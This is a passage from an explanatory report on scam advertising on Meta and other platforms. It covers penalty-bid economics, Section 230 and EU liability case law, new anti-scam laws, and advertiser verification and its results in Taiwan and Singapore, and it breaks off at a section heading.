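A penalty bid raises R. In the example, a 5% surcharge would raise the platform's revenue from the advertiser to $105, equal to its share of the harm from someone certain to be a fraudster. The platform would then have no financial reason to ban anyone. Hua and Spier leave such surcharges out of their main model, but note that they would make a platform more eager to keep harmful firms, so the law would have to impose more liability to compensate. Writers for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, think penalty bids are as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky ads as to keep scammers away, because Meta profits from the penalty.

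Stone said, however, that Meta's tests in the months after it introduced penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the penalty bids cost Meta money overall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were simply a way to profit from fraud.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose a 20% surcharge leads a scammer to buy 30% fewer ads, and harm falls in proportion. The platform's revenue drops from $100 to $84 and the harm from $1,000 to $700, so users are better off. But the platform now earns 12 cents for each dollar of harm instead of 10, which raises its threshold for a ban by a fifth, from 95% certainty of fraud to over 100%. It would no longer ban even an advertiser it knew was a scammer, although $700 of harm remains.

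Penalty bids therefore reduced harm if Meta would otherwise have let suspected scammers advertise at the normal price, but they may have increased it if Meta would otherwise have banned more of them. Stone's figures cannot show which is true, because they compare penalty bids with the earlier policy and not with a lower threshold for bans. Scam reports also miss victims who have not yet realised that they were cheated.

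In at least one case, Meta kept an advertiser and applied the surcharge when a ban was the obvious response. It had found in 2024 that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze, one of its 200 largest advertisers worldwide, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Meta later cut ties, without saying when, and Reuters found that the address listed for the company's headquarters did not exist.

*The Pollution Effect* (2011) proposes a surcharge on irrelevant search ads, similar to a pollution tax, because a bad ad may make people look at all ads a little less, which hurts the other advertisers. It treats clicks as a sign that people found an ad useful. That assumption fails for scams, because a successful scam ad gets plenty of clicks. Meta's system had a related weakness because it matched ads to people's interests, so users who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more scam ads.

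*Audited Auctions* (2026) proposes an auction in which each bidder pays a penalty based on the harm it causes others. Meta's surcharge depends on how suspicious an advertiser looks, which may have little to do with how much victims lose. Meta also keeps the money. If the surcharge went to victims or a public fund, scammers would face the same higher price, but Meta would earn no more from them, so its motive to ban them would be no weaker than it was without the surcharge.

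A surcharge also fails to deter advertisers who can afford it. A fraudster with high profit margins may pay it, while an honest, low-margin shop that Meta wrongly suspects may leave. Similarly, in Hua and Spier's model, a higher price does not drive out harmful firms that value access to users more than safe firms do, so the platform has to find and block them.

### Reputation, wrongful bans and small networks

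The removal rule leaves out the damage fraud does to a platform's own business. A Meta representative told British MPs that the company is "directly incentivised" to prevent fraud because it undermines users' experience, advertisers' trust and Meta's reputation, according to LBC's *Meta accused of not taking Facebook Marketplace fraud seriously*. Tim Loughton, one of the MPs, objected that the $5 billion Meta said it had spent on safety and security in a year was less than 4% of its revenue.

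Even modest damage to its reputation can make a platform much more willing to remove advertisers. If each fraudster also cost the platform $50 in lost users and honest advertisers, the threshold in the example would fall from 95% to about 65%, because the platform would compare $100 in revenue with $155 in costs. That is still far above society's threshold of 13%.

A platform's concern for its reputation also protects some victims better than others. In 2022 Meta told its staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. The company classed scam ads in general as a "low severity" problem. Someone who loses their savings to an unknown investment firm has much less influence over Meta's revenue than a brand that buys ads.

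A platform that depends on users' trust may still gain from tolerating some fraud. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a marketplace that labels its sellers as good or bad. In the model, the platform labels all the good sellers correctly because that brings more sales. It may also label some bad sellers as good, because it earns money from their sales too. It can do this only up to a point, since too many false labels would leave good sellers unable to compete.

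Meta appears to judge that, at least in the short run, the revenue it loses by acting against illicit advertising outweighs the trust it gains. It has told investors that these efforts "adversely affect our revenue" and that the future effect may be material.

Worry about banning honest businesses could also lead a platform to set a high threshold, but it explains little of a 95% threshold. A wrongful ban may cost the platform more than R, through appeals, bad publicity and the loss of a customer who might have stayed for years. But at 95% certainty, only one ban in twenty is wrong, if the estimates are accurate. Even if each wrongful ban cost the platform an extra $1,000, ten times what it earns from the advertiser, the liability share that fits a 95% threshold would rise only from about 10.5% to 16%.

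Wrongful bans matter to society too, because an honest business may depend on its ads. But for 95% to be the right threshold for society, an honest advertiser would have to create 19 times as much value as a fraudulent one destroys. That might be true for very mild misconduct, but it is hard to believe for investment fraud. This calculation assumes that Meta's estimates are accurate. If its systems were overconfident, and many advertisers with a score of 95% were honest, a high threshold would be easier to defend.

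It is unclear how far other large platforms behave like Meta. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that direct comparison is difficult because no platform publishes figures on how common scams are. Meta's own staff concluded in April 2025, after reviewing online forums where fraudsters discuss their methods, that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. They did not explain why. Google had already decided in 2020 to check the identity of all its advertisers, which Meta declined to do because of the cost. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) says the company now wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026.

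Small ad networks probably have weaker incentives than Meta to remove bad ads. Most readers never learn which network delivered an ad, so a small network has little public reputation to lose. It may also be unable to pay for the harm its ads cause. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof", and Hua and Spier cite Steven Shavell's 1986 finding that people and firms with few assets take too many risks and too little care. A network with $1 million in assets that carried ads defrauding people of $50 million could pay at most 2% of the losses, even if it were legally liable for all of them.

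This fits the measurements from 2014, when most of the networks with high rates of malicious ads were small, although there are other possible explanations, such as small networks having less money for scanning. It also means that raising the legal share of liability would have little effect on a network with almost nothing to lose. The larger exchanges that sell to it do have assets, and they can refuse to deal with it.

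## How liability shields apply to paid advertising

Under the removal rule, a platform's willingness to ban a suspected fraudster depends on its liability share. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a major reason that share is low. It forbids courts to treat the provider of an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, and it makes no exception for information the service was paid to display.

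Congress was reacting to a 1995 libel case in which a New York court treated Prodigy, an early internet service, as the publisher of a customer's libellous message because Prodigy had removed other messages it found offensive. At common law, a publisher was liable for whatever it published, while a distributor such as a bookshop was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the material was unlawful. An internet company could therefore protect itself by removing nothing, and Congress wanted to take away that incentive.

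In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a leading case on scam ads, Judge Ryan Nelson concludes that Congress meant to give online companies the protection that distributors already had. Courts had gone further by 1997, when a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that the shield covers even a company that knows the material is unlawful. An American platform can therefore usually leave a scam ad up after receiving a complaint without becoming liable for the ad's content.

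### The test courts use

Meta and Google are based in California, so many of the important cases reach the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), that court held that Section 230(c)(1) shields a defendant if it provides or uses an online service, the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information came from someone else. Nobody disputes that Meta meets the first condition.

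To decide whether a claim treats a platform as a publisher, courts look at the legal duty the platform allegedly broke. In *Barnes*, a man posted fake profiles of his former girlfriend with nude photographs, and Yahoo promised her it would remove them but did not. The court barred her negligence claim because removing content is part of a publisher's job, but it let her sue over the broken promise because the promise created a separate duty.

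Courts also ask what the duty would require. The shield blocks claims based on a duty to monitor other people's content, but it may not block claims based on a duty to warn. In a 2016 case, a court allowed a woman to sue a modelling website's owner, who allegedly knew rapists were using the site to find victims and did not tell her. The owner could have warned her without removing any content.

The third condition depends on who created the information, and the law counts anyone who helped to create or develop it "in whole or in part". Read literally, that might include a platform that merely resized a picture. The Ninth Circuit therefore asks whether the platform contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In 2008 the court held that Roommates.com had done so by making people state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children before they could look for a room,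 because housing law may forbid landlords to choose tenants on those grounds. A dating site that asks similar questions does not contribute materially if a user then lies about someone in a profile, because the site has supplied what courts call a neutral tool.

### From Goddard v. Google to Calise v. Meta

A federal trial court in California applied this test to search ads in *Goddard v. Google* (2009). Jenna Goddard clicked on ads for mobile phone services and said the advertisers charged her fraudulently. She argued that Google had helped create the ads, because its keyword tool suggested "free ringtone" to advertisers who typed "ringtone". The court dismissed the case, holding that the tool was neutral because advertisers could ignore the suggestion. She could not rely on Google's rules for advertisers either, because Google had not promised her that it would enforce them. In *Ninth Circuit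 Does More Damage to Section 230*, Eric Goldman cites the case as an early example of a long practice of applying the shield to scam ads. Goldman is a law professor at Santa Clara University who generally favours a broad shield.

*Calise* narrowed that practice. Christopher Calise had paid for a car engine kit that never arrived, and Anastasia Groschen had bought a toy that looked nothing like the one in the ad. They alleged that Meta told staff to ignore violations and sought advertisers in China despite knowing that nearly 30% of those advertisers' ads broke its rules. The Ninth Circuit held that the shield blocked their claims for negligence, unfair competition and unjust enrichment, but not their claims that Meta had broken its contract with them.

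The court considered Meta's sales efforts in China neutral because they also brought in honest advertisers. By this reasoning, a platform can recruit advertisers in a market where it knows fraud is common and still keep its liability shield.

Nelson wrote the court's opinion and a separate one criticising the precedents he had followed. He argued that when a company profits from unlawful content, the shield seems to encourage "willful blindness". He suggested that the court return to the distributor rule, under which a platform is liable for content it knows, or should know, is unlawful. On that reading, he doubted that the shield should have blocked the claims so early in the case.

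### When the platform helps to write the ad

Two weeks later, a trial judge in the same circuit let part of *Forrest v. Meta* go ahead. Scammers had used the face of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, in ads for fake investments. Forrest alleged that Meta's software had assembled and optimised those ads. The judge held that Meta could not use the shield to end the case at the outset, because whether its software had made a material contribution depended on disputed facts. The judge did not decide whether Meta had helped create the ads.

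The argument in *Bouck v. Meta* was about generative AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026) sets out the allegations. An account called "AI Investment" ran an ad in which Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, seemed to promise returns of 30 to 40% a day. People who responded ended up in WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers told them to buy shares in a Chinese education company. The price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days. The scammers' partners then sold their shares, and the price fell to 15 cents. The victims say they lost more than $300 million.

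Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes the three Meta tools at issue. One chooses an ad's images and layout, another combines an advertiser's pictures and text in new ways, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, can generate new images and text. When a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about making 10% a week, it added lines including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that if Meta's AI had written some of the false statements, as the victims alleged, Section 230 did not cover those statements.

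On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which financial advisers complained that scammers had used their identities in similar ads. The advisers argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that Seeborg considered amplification a neutral tool because the scammers alone had chosen what the ads said. The law firm Finnegan treats the two rulings as guidance on what a complaint needs to allege.

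As a result, Meta may lose the shield if its software rewords a fraudulent ad, but keeps it if the software finds the people most likely to believe the ad, even though this targeting may well do more harm than the rewording.

In June, Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* victims' case under a 1998 law that bars large class actions based on state law if they concern false statements that led people to buy or sell nationally traded securities. The law applied because the victims had argued that Meta itself made some of the false statements, the same argument that had overcome Section 230. Goldman calls it a "switcheroo" when plaintiffs get past Section 230 but lose on other grounds. The victims could still try a claim under federal securities law. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* presents this as a new option, but Goldman doubts that the victims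 will use it because such claims have demanding requirements.

### One scam ad, claim by claim

Whether a liability shield covers the Subramanian ad depends heavily on the type of claim. The table applies the Ninth Circuit's test and Seeborg's two rulings. Seeborg's rulings are from a trial court, so other judges need not follow them.

| Claim by a victim | The platform only sold, targeted and showed the ad | The platform's AI also wrote part of it |
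|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting fraud | Shield applies | Claim can proceed if the platform knew of the fraud |
| Negligence | Shield applies | Claim can proceed |
| Breach of contract | Shield does not apply, but the platform must have made a binding promise | Same |
| Unfair competition | Shield applies | Shield probably does not apply, by the reasoning in *Bouck* |

For the fraud claim, victims must show that Meta knew about this particular fraud, not just that scams were common, and gave it substantial help. Seeborg accepted that Meta might have learned of the fraud when its review system checked the ads, because they were "facially ridiculous". Meta replied that software did the checking. Seeborg found this argument "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software.

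Tushnet objects that nobody at Meta had specific knowledge, and that the ruling punishes a company for automated review when it could have chosen not to review ads at all. If so, the ruling brings back the incentive to avoid review, which worried Congress in 1996. She adds that victims may struggle to show it was reasonable to believe an ad so absurd that any check should have caught it.

In *Calise*, the Ninth Circuit assumed that Meta had a duty to protect its users from fraud, but still blocked the negligence claim because Meta could fulfil that duty only by vetting ads. It treated unjust enrichment, a claim for the return of Meta's profits, the same way. Nelson wrote that the shield would be "a dead letter" if users could recover for third-party ads through unfair competition claims.

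The contract claim gets past the shield, but its success depends on the wording of the platform's terms. Facebook's terms said that if Meta learned of harmful conduct, "we will take appropriate action". After *Calise* returned to the trial court, Judge Jeffrey White ruled in September 2025 that this passage and a similar one were clear promises, and that the users had plausibly alleged Meta broke them. He also refused to apply Meta's clause capping damages at a very low amount. Seeborg, by contrast, held in *Bouck* that the terms those victims relied on were aspirational and imposed duties only on users.

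MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Suit Over Scam Ads* reported in 2024 that Goldman expected the contract claim to fail. After White's ruling, Goldman asked in *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions* who decides what is "appropriate". Meta had removed the advertiser who cheated Calise, but the advertiser came back under another name. Goldman also warned that the ruling could make Meta liable for every scam on its platform, since any self-service ad system will let some through.

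White allowed Meta to seek an early appeal, and the Ninth Circuit now has the case. Meta argues that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). The users reply that Meta has the capacity to keep scammers off the platform (MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026)). Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026) supports the users, arguing that a company should not be able to promise safety to attract users and then disclaim the promise.

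Even if the users win, the victory might not last, because Meta could remove the promise from its terms. The rule would then favour platforms that promise nothing. Before 2014, the Federal Trade Commission's focus on false statements similarly favoured ad companies that made no promises.

### Suits by governments, consumer groups and victims

Since Reuters reported on Meta's internal documents, several public authorities have sued the company under consumer-protection laws. The US Virgin Islands sued first, in December 2025. Its attorney general accuses Meta of knowingly profiting from scam ads and breaking its public promises to fight them, according to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*. The suit also alleges harm to children.

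In May 2026, Santa Clara County sued Meta on behalf of the people of California. The county alleges that Meta's AI tools help write scam ads, and that some of the "Business Partners" Meta recommends openly offer to place them (*Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution*, 2026, by BLB&G, a law firm that represents the county). The county wants penalties, repayment of victims' losses and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

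On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue over scam ads. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office) says that Meta gave fraudsters design help, targeting and analytics while telling the public that it worked to stop them. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said the attorney general had refused to discuss the company's protections.

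These complaints try to avoid the shield by alleging that Meta helped to create the ads, as in *Bouck*, and that Meta made misleading statements of its own. The second argument may be safer, because a company's statements about itself are not information from someone else. Losing on it can also be expensive for the company. The day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a case that did not concern scam ads, after a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the privacy of their data.

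The Consumer Federation of America, an association of non-profit consumer groups, sued Meta in Washington, DC, in April 2026. In July it contested Meta's Section 230 defence, telling the court that sweeping immunity "is not the law" (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)).

All these claims remain allegations, and some go beyond the leaked documents. The Virgin Islands announcement attributes about 10% of Meta's revenue to fraudulent ads, but the documents' estimate also covered ads for illegal casinos and banned goods. AARP's *Meta Allowed and Profited From Scam Ads, Lawsuit Claims* reports that the Consumer Federation accuses Meta of earning 10% of its profits from ads it knew were high-risk, but the estimate was a share of revenue.

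Suits by private victims have had mixed results at best:

- **Suddeth.** The advisers filed a new complaint but dropped their claims about the ads, and now say that the impersonation happened only in WhatsApp chats. Meta calls this concession "fatal". Its motion to dismiss was before Seeborg in August 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*.
- **Other share scams.** In July 2026 another judge followed *Bouck* and dismissed two cases under the securities class-action law. The investors have appealed (Mealey's' *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026)).
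- **Property scams.** A federal judge threw out a suit over fraudsters' real estate ads in June (MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026)).
- **Crypto scams.** Three users filed a class action in San Francisco in September. They say that ads led them to WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to transfer money or cryptocurrency and then refused withdrawals (MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026)).

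The crypto suit also alleges that Meta took part in creating the ads. It may have a better chance than *Bouck* of avoiding dismissal under the securities law, because the victims apparently sent money to scammers rather than buying nationally traded shares. None of the rulings described here decided whether Meta did what the plaintiffs allege. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim.

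### The European hosting exemption

European law also shields platforms. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, exempts services that store information for their users from liability for illegal content if they have no actual knowledge of it. If a victim seeks damages, the service must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps the exemption only if it quickly removes the content or blocks access to it.

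A sufficiently precise complaint can therefore end the exemption for a particular ad, whereas under *Zeran* such a complaint makes no difference. The Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post. A service also does not lose the exemption merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content. This rule addresses the Prodigy problem without protecting a company that finds a scam and leaves it up.

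A service can also lose the exemption by playing an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. In *Google France* (2010), a case about search ads, the EU's Court of Justice held that taking payment and setting prices did not make Google active, but that helping to write an ad's message could. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), it held that eBay would be active if it had helped sellers to optimise or promote their offers. The second ruling goes further than *Suddeth*, which left the promotion of ads under the American shield.

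In 2019, after scammers used the television producer John de Mol's face in bitcoin ads on Facebook, a Dutch court ordered the company to keep the ads off its platform. The court rejected Facebook's argument that it was a neutral channel because it found the company's role in advertising, its main business, too active.

How this law would treat a fraud score is less clear. The Court of Justice held in 2021 that a platform does not lose the exemption just because it knows in general that users post illegal content. But Meta's fraud scores concern particular advertisers, so a court could reasonably decide that a score of 90%, which is too low for a ban under Meta's policy, made the illegality apparent.

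The Court of Justice limited the exemption in another way on 2 December 2025. In *Russmedia*, an unknown person placed an ad on a Romanian classified-ads site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The operator removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

The court held that, under EU data-protection law, the operator shared responsibility for the personal data in the ad. Before publishing ads, the operator of such a marketplace must identify those that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or sex life. It must then check that the advertiser is that person or has their explicit consent, and refuse the ad otherwise. The operator could not use the hosting exemption, then part of an older directive, to avoid these duties.

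*Russmedia* matters for malicious advertising because quick removal was not enough. Its effect on scam ads may be limited because the duty to check ads in advance concerns sensitive data, and a fake investment ad with a banker's face normally contains only ordinary personal data. The banker might have a data-protection claim, but someone who lost money would find it harder to use the ruling, since the ad misused another person's data.

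### Did the shield cause the problem?

The removal rule offers the best argument that the liability shield led platforms to keep fraudulent advertisers. Under this rule, a platform that bears a small enough share of liability keeps even proven fraudsters, and a law that blocks most victims' claims could easily keep the share that small. Meta's compliance in Taiwan, under threat of large fines, fits this explanation.

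The shield probably also delayed standards for checking advertisers. When a judge dismisses a case at the outset, the plaintiffs seldom see the company's internal documents, and the court doesn't have to decide what counts as a reasonable check on advertisers. For example, the public learned of Meta's 95% threshold only from leaked documents.

However, scam ads are common in countries without Section 230. The ads with Forrest's face ran in Australia, and police in Singapore have complained to Meta about scams there. The European Commission's provisional finding against Meta also concerns a market where platforms lose their liability exemption for an ad once they know about it. These comparisons are imperfect because Europe still protects a platform that has not learned of a particular ad, and Meta may design its systems largely around American law and then use them everywhere.

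The shield protects all American ad companies, so it also cannot explain why some carry far more malicious ads than others. In the open ad exchanges of 2011, some companies did not know what they were delivering, so a rule that held companies liable only for malicious ads they knowingly delivered would have excused them too.

Many scammers are beyond the reach of any country's courts, which helps explain why scam ads are so widespread. By Hua and Spier's reasoning, this also strengthens the case for making platforms liable.

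Repealing the shield might still change little, because a platform's liability share rises only if victims recover money from it. Someone who overpaid for a toy will rarely hire a lawyer, and the *Bouck* victims overcame the shield but still lost. On this evidence, Section 230 is one of several reasons platforms pay for so little of the harm, and probably an important one in the United States. Fines like Taiwan's raise a platform's costs even when victims don't sue.

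## Legal duties and identity checks for advertisers

Since 2023, Britain, Australia, Taiwan and Singapore have passed laws that require platforms to act against scams, and the EU is close to adopting another. These laws differ most in what triggers the duty.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the platform must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, sections 38 and 39 | Being one of the largest social media or search services | Use proportionate systems to keep users from seeing fraudulent ads, and quickly remove those it learns about | Passed in 2023; consultation on the draft code closed on 2 October 2026 |
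| EU Payment Services Regulation | Learning of fraudulent content from a report | Remove it, or repay banks that refund the victims | Final parliamentary vote due on 14 December |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Belonging to an industry the government has designated | Take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams | Passed in February 2025; binds an industry only after designation |
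| Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act | Selling an ad on a large platform | Verify the advertiser | In force since 2024 |
| Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act | Government designation of the service | Verify advertisers | Passed in 2023; verification in force |

The British duty applies before anyone complains, but the word "proportionate" is vague, so Ofcom has to specify the details in a code of practice. A company that follows the final code will count as having met its duty, so the code is a safe harbour with detailed conditions. The maximum fine for a breach is 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ofcom estimates that British victims lose more than £200 million a year to scam ads.

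Under the EU's payments regulation, a platform that fails to remove fraudulent content after someone reports it to the platform will be liable to payment firms that have reimbursed defrauded customers, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the national governments adopted the text by 27 votes to 0. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before late 2028.

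Under this rule, the platform owes money only where a bank has paid a refund. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) explains that banks must refund customers tricked by a scammer posing as their bank. If the scammer poses as an investment adviser, the payment still counts as authorised and the new refund right does not apply. A platform that ignored complaints about the fake Subramanian ad would therefore probably owe nothing. It could owe money for malvertising that steals a banking password, because the bank must refund transfers that the thief makes. To help prevent investment scams, the regulation also requires advertisers of financial services to show the largest platforms that they are authorised to sell them.

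In Australia, a company has to act once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam. This threshold is much lower than Meta's 95%, and an advertiser with a fraud score of 60% would probably meet it. The law also protects a company from civil claims for up to 28 days while it investigates a suspect it has blocked in good faith, as long as the response is proportionate and the company promptly reverses any mistake.

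The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It also requires platforms to show on whose behalf an ad appears and who paid for it, but it does not specify how to check those names. In its provisional finding against Meta, the European Commission said that this risk had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. The Commission's suggested remedies include verifying advertisers and sharing warnings with banks.

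### How an identity check works

A passport shows who someone is, but not whether they work for the bank whose logo is in their ad. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 3* (2026) therefore focuses on the link between the account holder and the business. The platform would have to establish this link before showing the account's ads to any British user.

Suppose someone opens an account to advertise a furniture shop. The platform could send a one-time code to an email address on the shop's own web domain, or ask the person to add a code to the domain's settings, which requires control of the domain. It could also look for the person's name among the company's officers in the public register, or make a small test payment to a company credit card. Ofcom mentions passports and driving licences as options but does not require them.

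The platform would then compare the new account's payment details, phone number and other data with its records of banned advertisers. It would also look for signs of risk, such as an account created suspiciously fast or a supposedly British company missing from the British register. If the signs are worrying but inconclusive, the platform could limit the account's spending, audience or targeting, or review each ad before it runs, instead of banning the account or charging it more.

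Financial ads often need a further check, because a real company may not be licensed to sell investments. Meta's *Verification and transparency requirements for advertisers targeting users in India* (2025) requires advertisers of securities to supply their registration with the Indian regulator, and the verified details appear on the ad. Exempt advertisers can verify their identity or business instead. Google's programme for financial advertisers covered 42 countries by June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Ofcom proposes scam ad code*.

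The identity check itself can be cheap. One of Gurley and Allen's interviewees said verifying an identity document costs about a dollar. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). The two prices may cover different amounts of work. A $20 fee is trivial for an advertiser who spends thousands of dollars, but it would take a fifth of the revenue from one who spends $100. Meta said it turned the vendor down because the vendor's process was too slow, regardless of cost.

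Platforms worry more about honest advertisers giving up partway through identity checks. Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that companies make buying ads as easy as possible because any extra step reduces the number of advertisers, including legitimate ones. Some people also don't trust platforms with their identity documents.

### Does fraud have to be impossible or only unprofitable?

Gurley and Allen argue that checks can be imperfect as long as they make fraud "not worth the effort". Suppose a fraudster makes $200 a day from an account after paying for the ads, and the platform bans the account after three days. The fraudster has made $600 and will buy a replacement account if it costs $30, about the most that Horwitz paid resellers in his test of Meta.

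An identity check would end this business if it raised the price of a replacement account above $600. The platform could also end it by banning each account within about three and a half hours, before the account earned back its $30 price. Weaker measures could work in combination. If a spending limit cut the profit to $20 a day and the platform banned the account within a day, the fraudster would lose $10 on each account. All these dollar amounts except the $30 are illustrative.

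The calculation also shows that verification does little without bans, because a fraudster who can keep using an account after being caught has to pass the check only once. Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that a platform may ban a user for one piece of illegal content yet keep an advertiser who has posted 15 fraudulent ones. They recommended harsher penalties for repeat offenders and an end to single-use payment methods such as prepaid cards, which make it easy for banned advertisers to return.

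The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Gurley and Allen relied on ten one-hour interviews, and did not measure fraudsters' profits or compare fraud before and after a platform introduced checks. Ofcom paid for the report and cites it in support of its draft code. Ofcom's other evidence that checks work is largely statements by Meta and Google and a comparison with banks, which have to verify their customers. Google says it suspended 39.2 million advertiser accounts in 2024, most of them before they had shown an ad. This suggests that early checks can stop many accounts, but it doesn't show how many fraudsters got through.

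Whether fraud is worth the effort on one platform also depends on the alternatives. The interviewees said that fraudsters test several platforms to see which offers the best opportunity, so a check on one may send them to another, as happened with malvertising.

### Stolen accounts, rented accounts and agencies

A fraudster who cannot pass an identity check can take over an account whose owner has already passed one. Gurley and Allen describe the theft of an account that a musician had used to buy ads years earlier. The thief gets the musician's reputation and perhaps a working payment card. Another target is an account that a local politician got approved for political ads and stopped using after the campaign. Nobody is watching the account, and its genuine history makes a sudden burst of ads look less suspicious to automated systems than a burst from a new account.

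Stronger logins can prevent the theft of advertising accounts, but identity checks at sign-up cannot. Even codes sent by text message, the weakest common form of two-step login, protect most people who are not the target of a sophisticated attack. Each code costs the platform about half a cent. Ofcom's draft code of practice would require extra login security on every advertising account and an easy way to report a stolen one. After a report, the platform still has to work out who the real owner is, and a mistake would return the account to the thief.

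The owner of a rented account knowingly lets a stranger advertise under it, so the name on file is real but isn't the advertiser's. Verification helps here mainly by giving the platform somebody to punish. Ofcom's draft would require a platform to block a new account that it connects to a banned advertiser, even if the account's other holders had done nothing wrong.

Agencies are harder to check because they have a legitimate reason to advertise for other people. Ofcom proposes that a platform contact at least one of an agency's clients and ask it to vouch for the agency. An agency with one honest client and twenty fraudulent ones could pass this test. The draft partly addresses this gap by requiring new checks after important changes, such as when an agency starts to advertise a much better-known brand than before.

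Fraudsters can also register a real company in a country that does few checks on registrants. The platform may then verify every document correctly and still learn very little about the people behind the business.

Verification can still hinder advertisers who use these methods. In an article carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Horwitz wrote that when he tried to place his investment ads through rented agency accounts, Meta's system blocked him from targeting Taiwan and Singapore, where advertisers had to verify themselves, but allowed him to target the United States, Britain and the EU. This was a single test, and a determined criminal might have found a verified account to rent.

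### Results in Taiwan and Singapore

In 2023, Taiwan ordered platforms to verify financial advertisers. Regulators gave Meta extra time to comply, then lost patience and extended the rule to all advertisers, with fines that persuaded Meta to comply. In 2025, Taiwan fined the company about $590,000 for four violations.

Meta calculated that, before the wider rule took effect, about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one rule against false advertising or banned products. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger reductions, telling Reuters that stricter regulation had cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads that impersonate people by 94%.

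The estimates measure different things. In its tests, Meta tried to isolate verification and measured its immediate effect. The ministry's figures cover two kinds of scam over about a year. During that time, Taiwan also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads, opened a portal for public complaints and set up partnerships to detect scams, so verification may have contributed a lot or only a little to the 96%. Fraudsters may also have switched to scams outside the ministry's two categories.

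Verified advertisers also ran problematic ads. One of Meta's analyses found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that refers to the total amount, verified advertisers still accounted for a third. The comparison also overstates what compulsory checks can do, because honest businesses are probably more willing to volunteer for a check, and requiring fraudsters to complete one would not make them honest.

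Singapore's experience is another reason for caution. Its home affairs ministry said in late 2025 that Meta's products had "persistently been the most common platforms used by scammers". The ministry planned to widen its verification rules and require facial recognition against some kinds of impersonation.

Some of the scam ads moved abroad. An advertiser on Meta can choose several countries for one campaign, and Meta's software decides where to show the ads. When the new rule blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, the software showed the ads more often in the other chosen countries. Meta's staff wrote that revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that harm would move in the same way. The 29% fall in Taiwan therefore overstates the global benefit, though nobody has published a figure for how much harm moved.

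Counts of scam ads are also weak evidence because a platform may know how the regulator counts. In Japan, Meta's staff searched its public ad archive as they expected officials to, and deleted the scam ads they found. Stone replied that this also removed the ads from the platform. Still, ads that officials were likely to search for would disappear faster than the rest. None of these figures measures victims' financial losses, which could fall by much less than the number of ads if the most effective scams remain.

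### Why Meta put off universal verification

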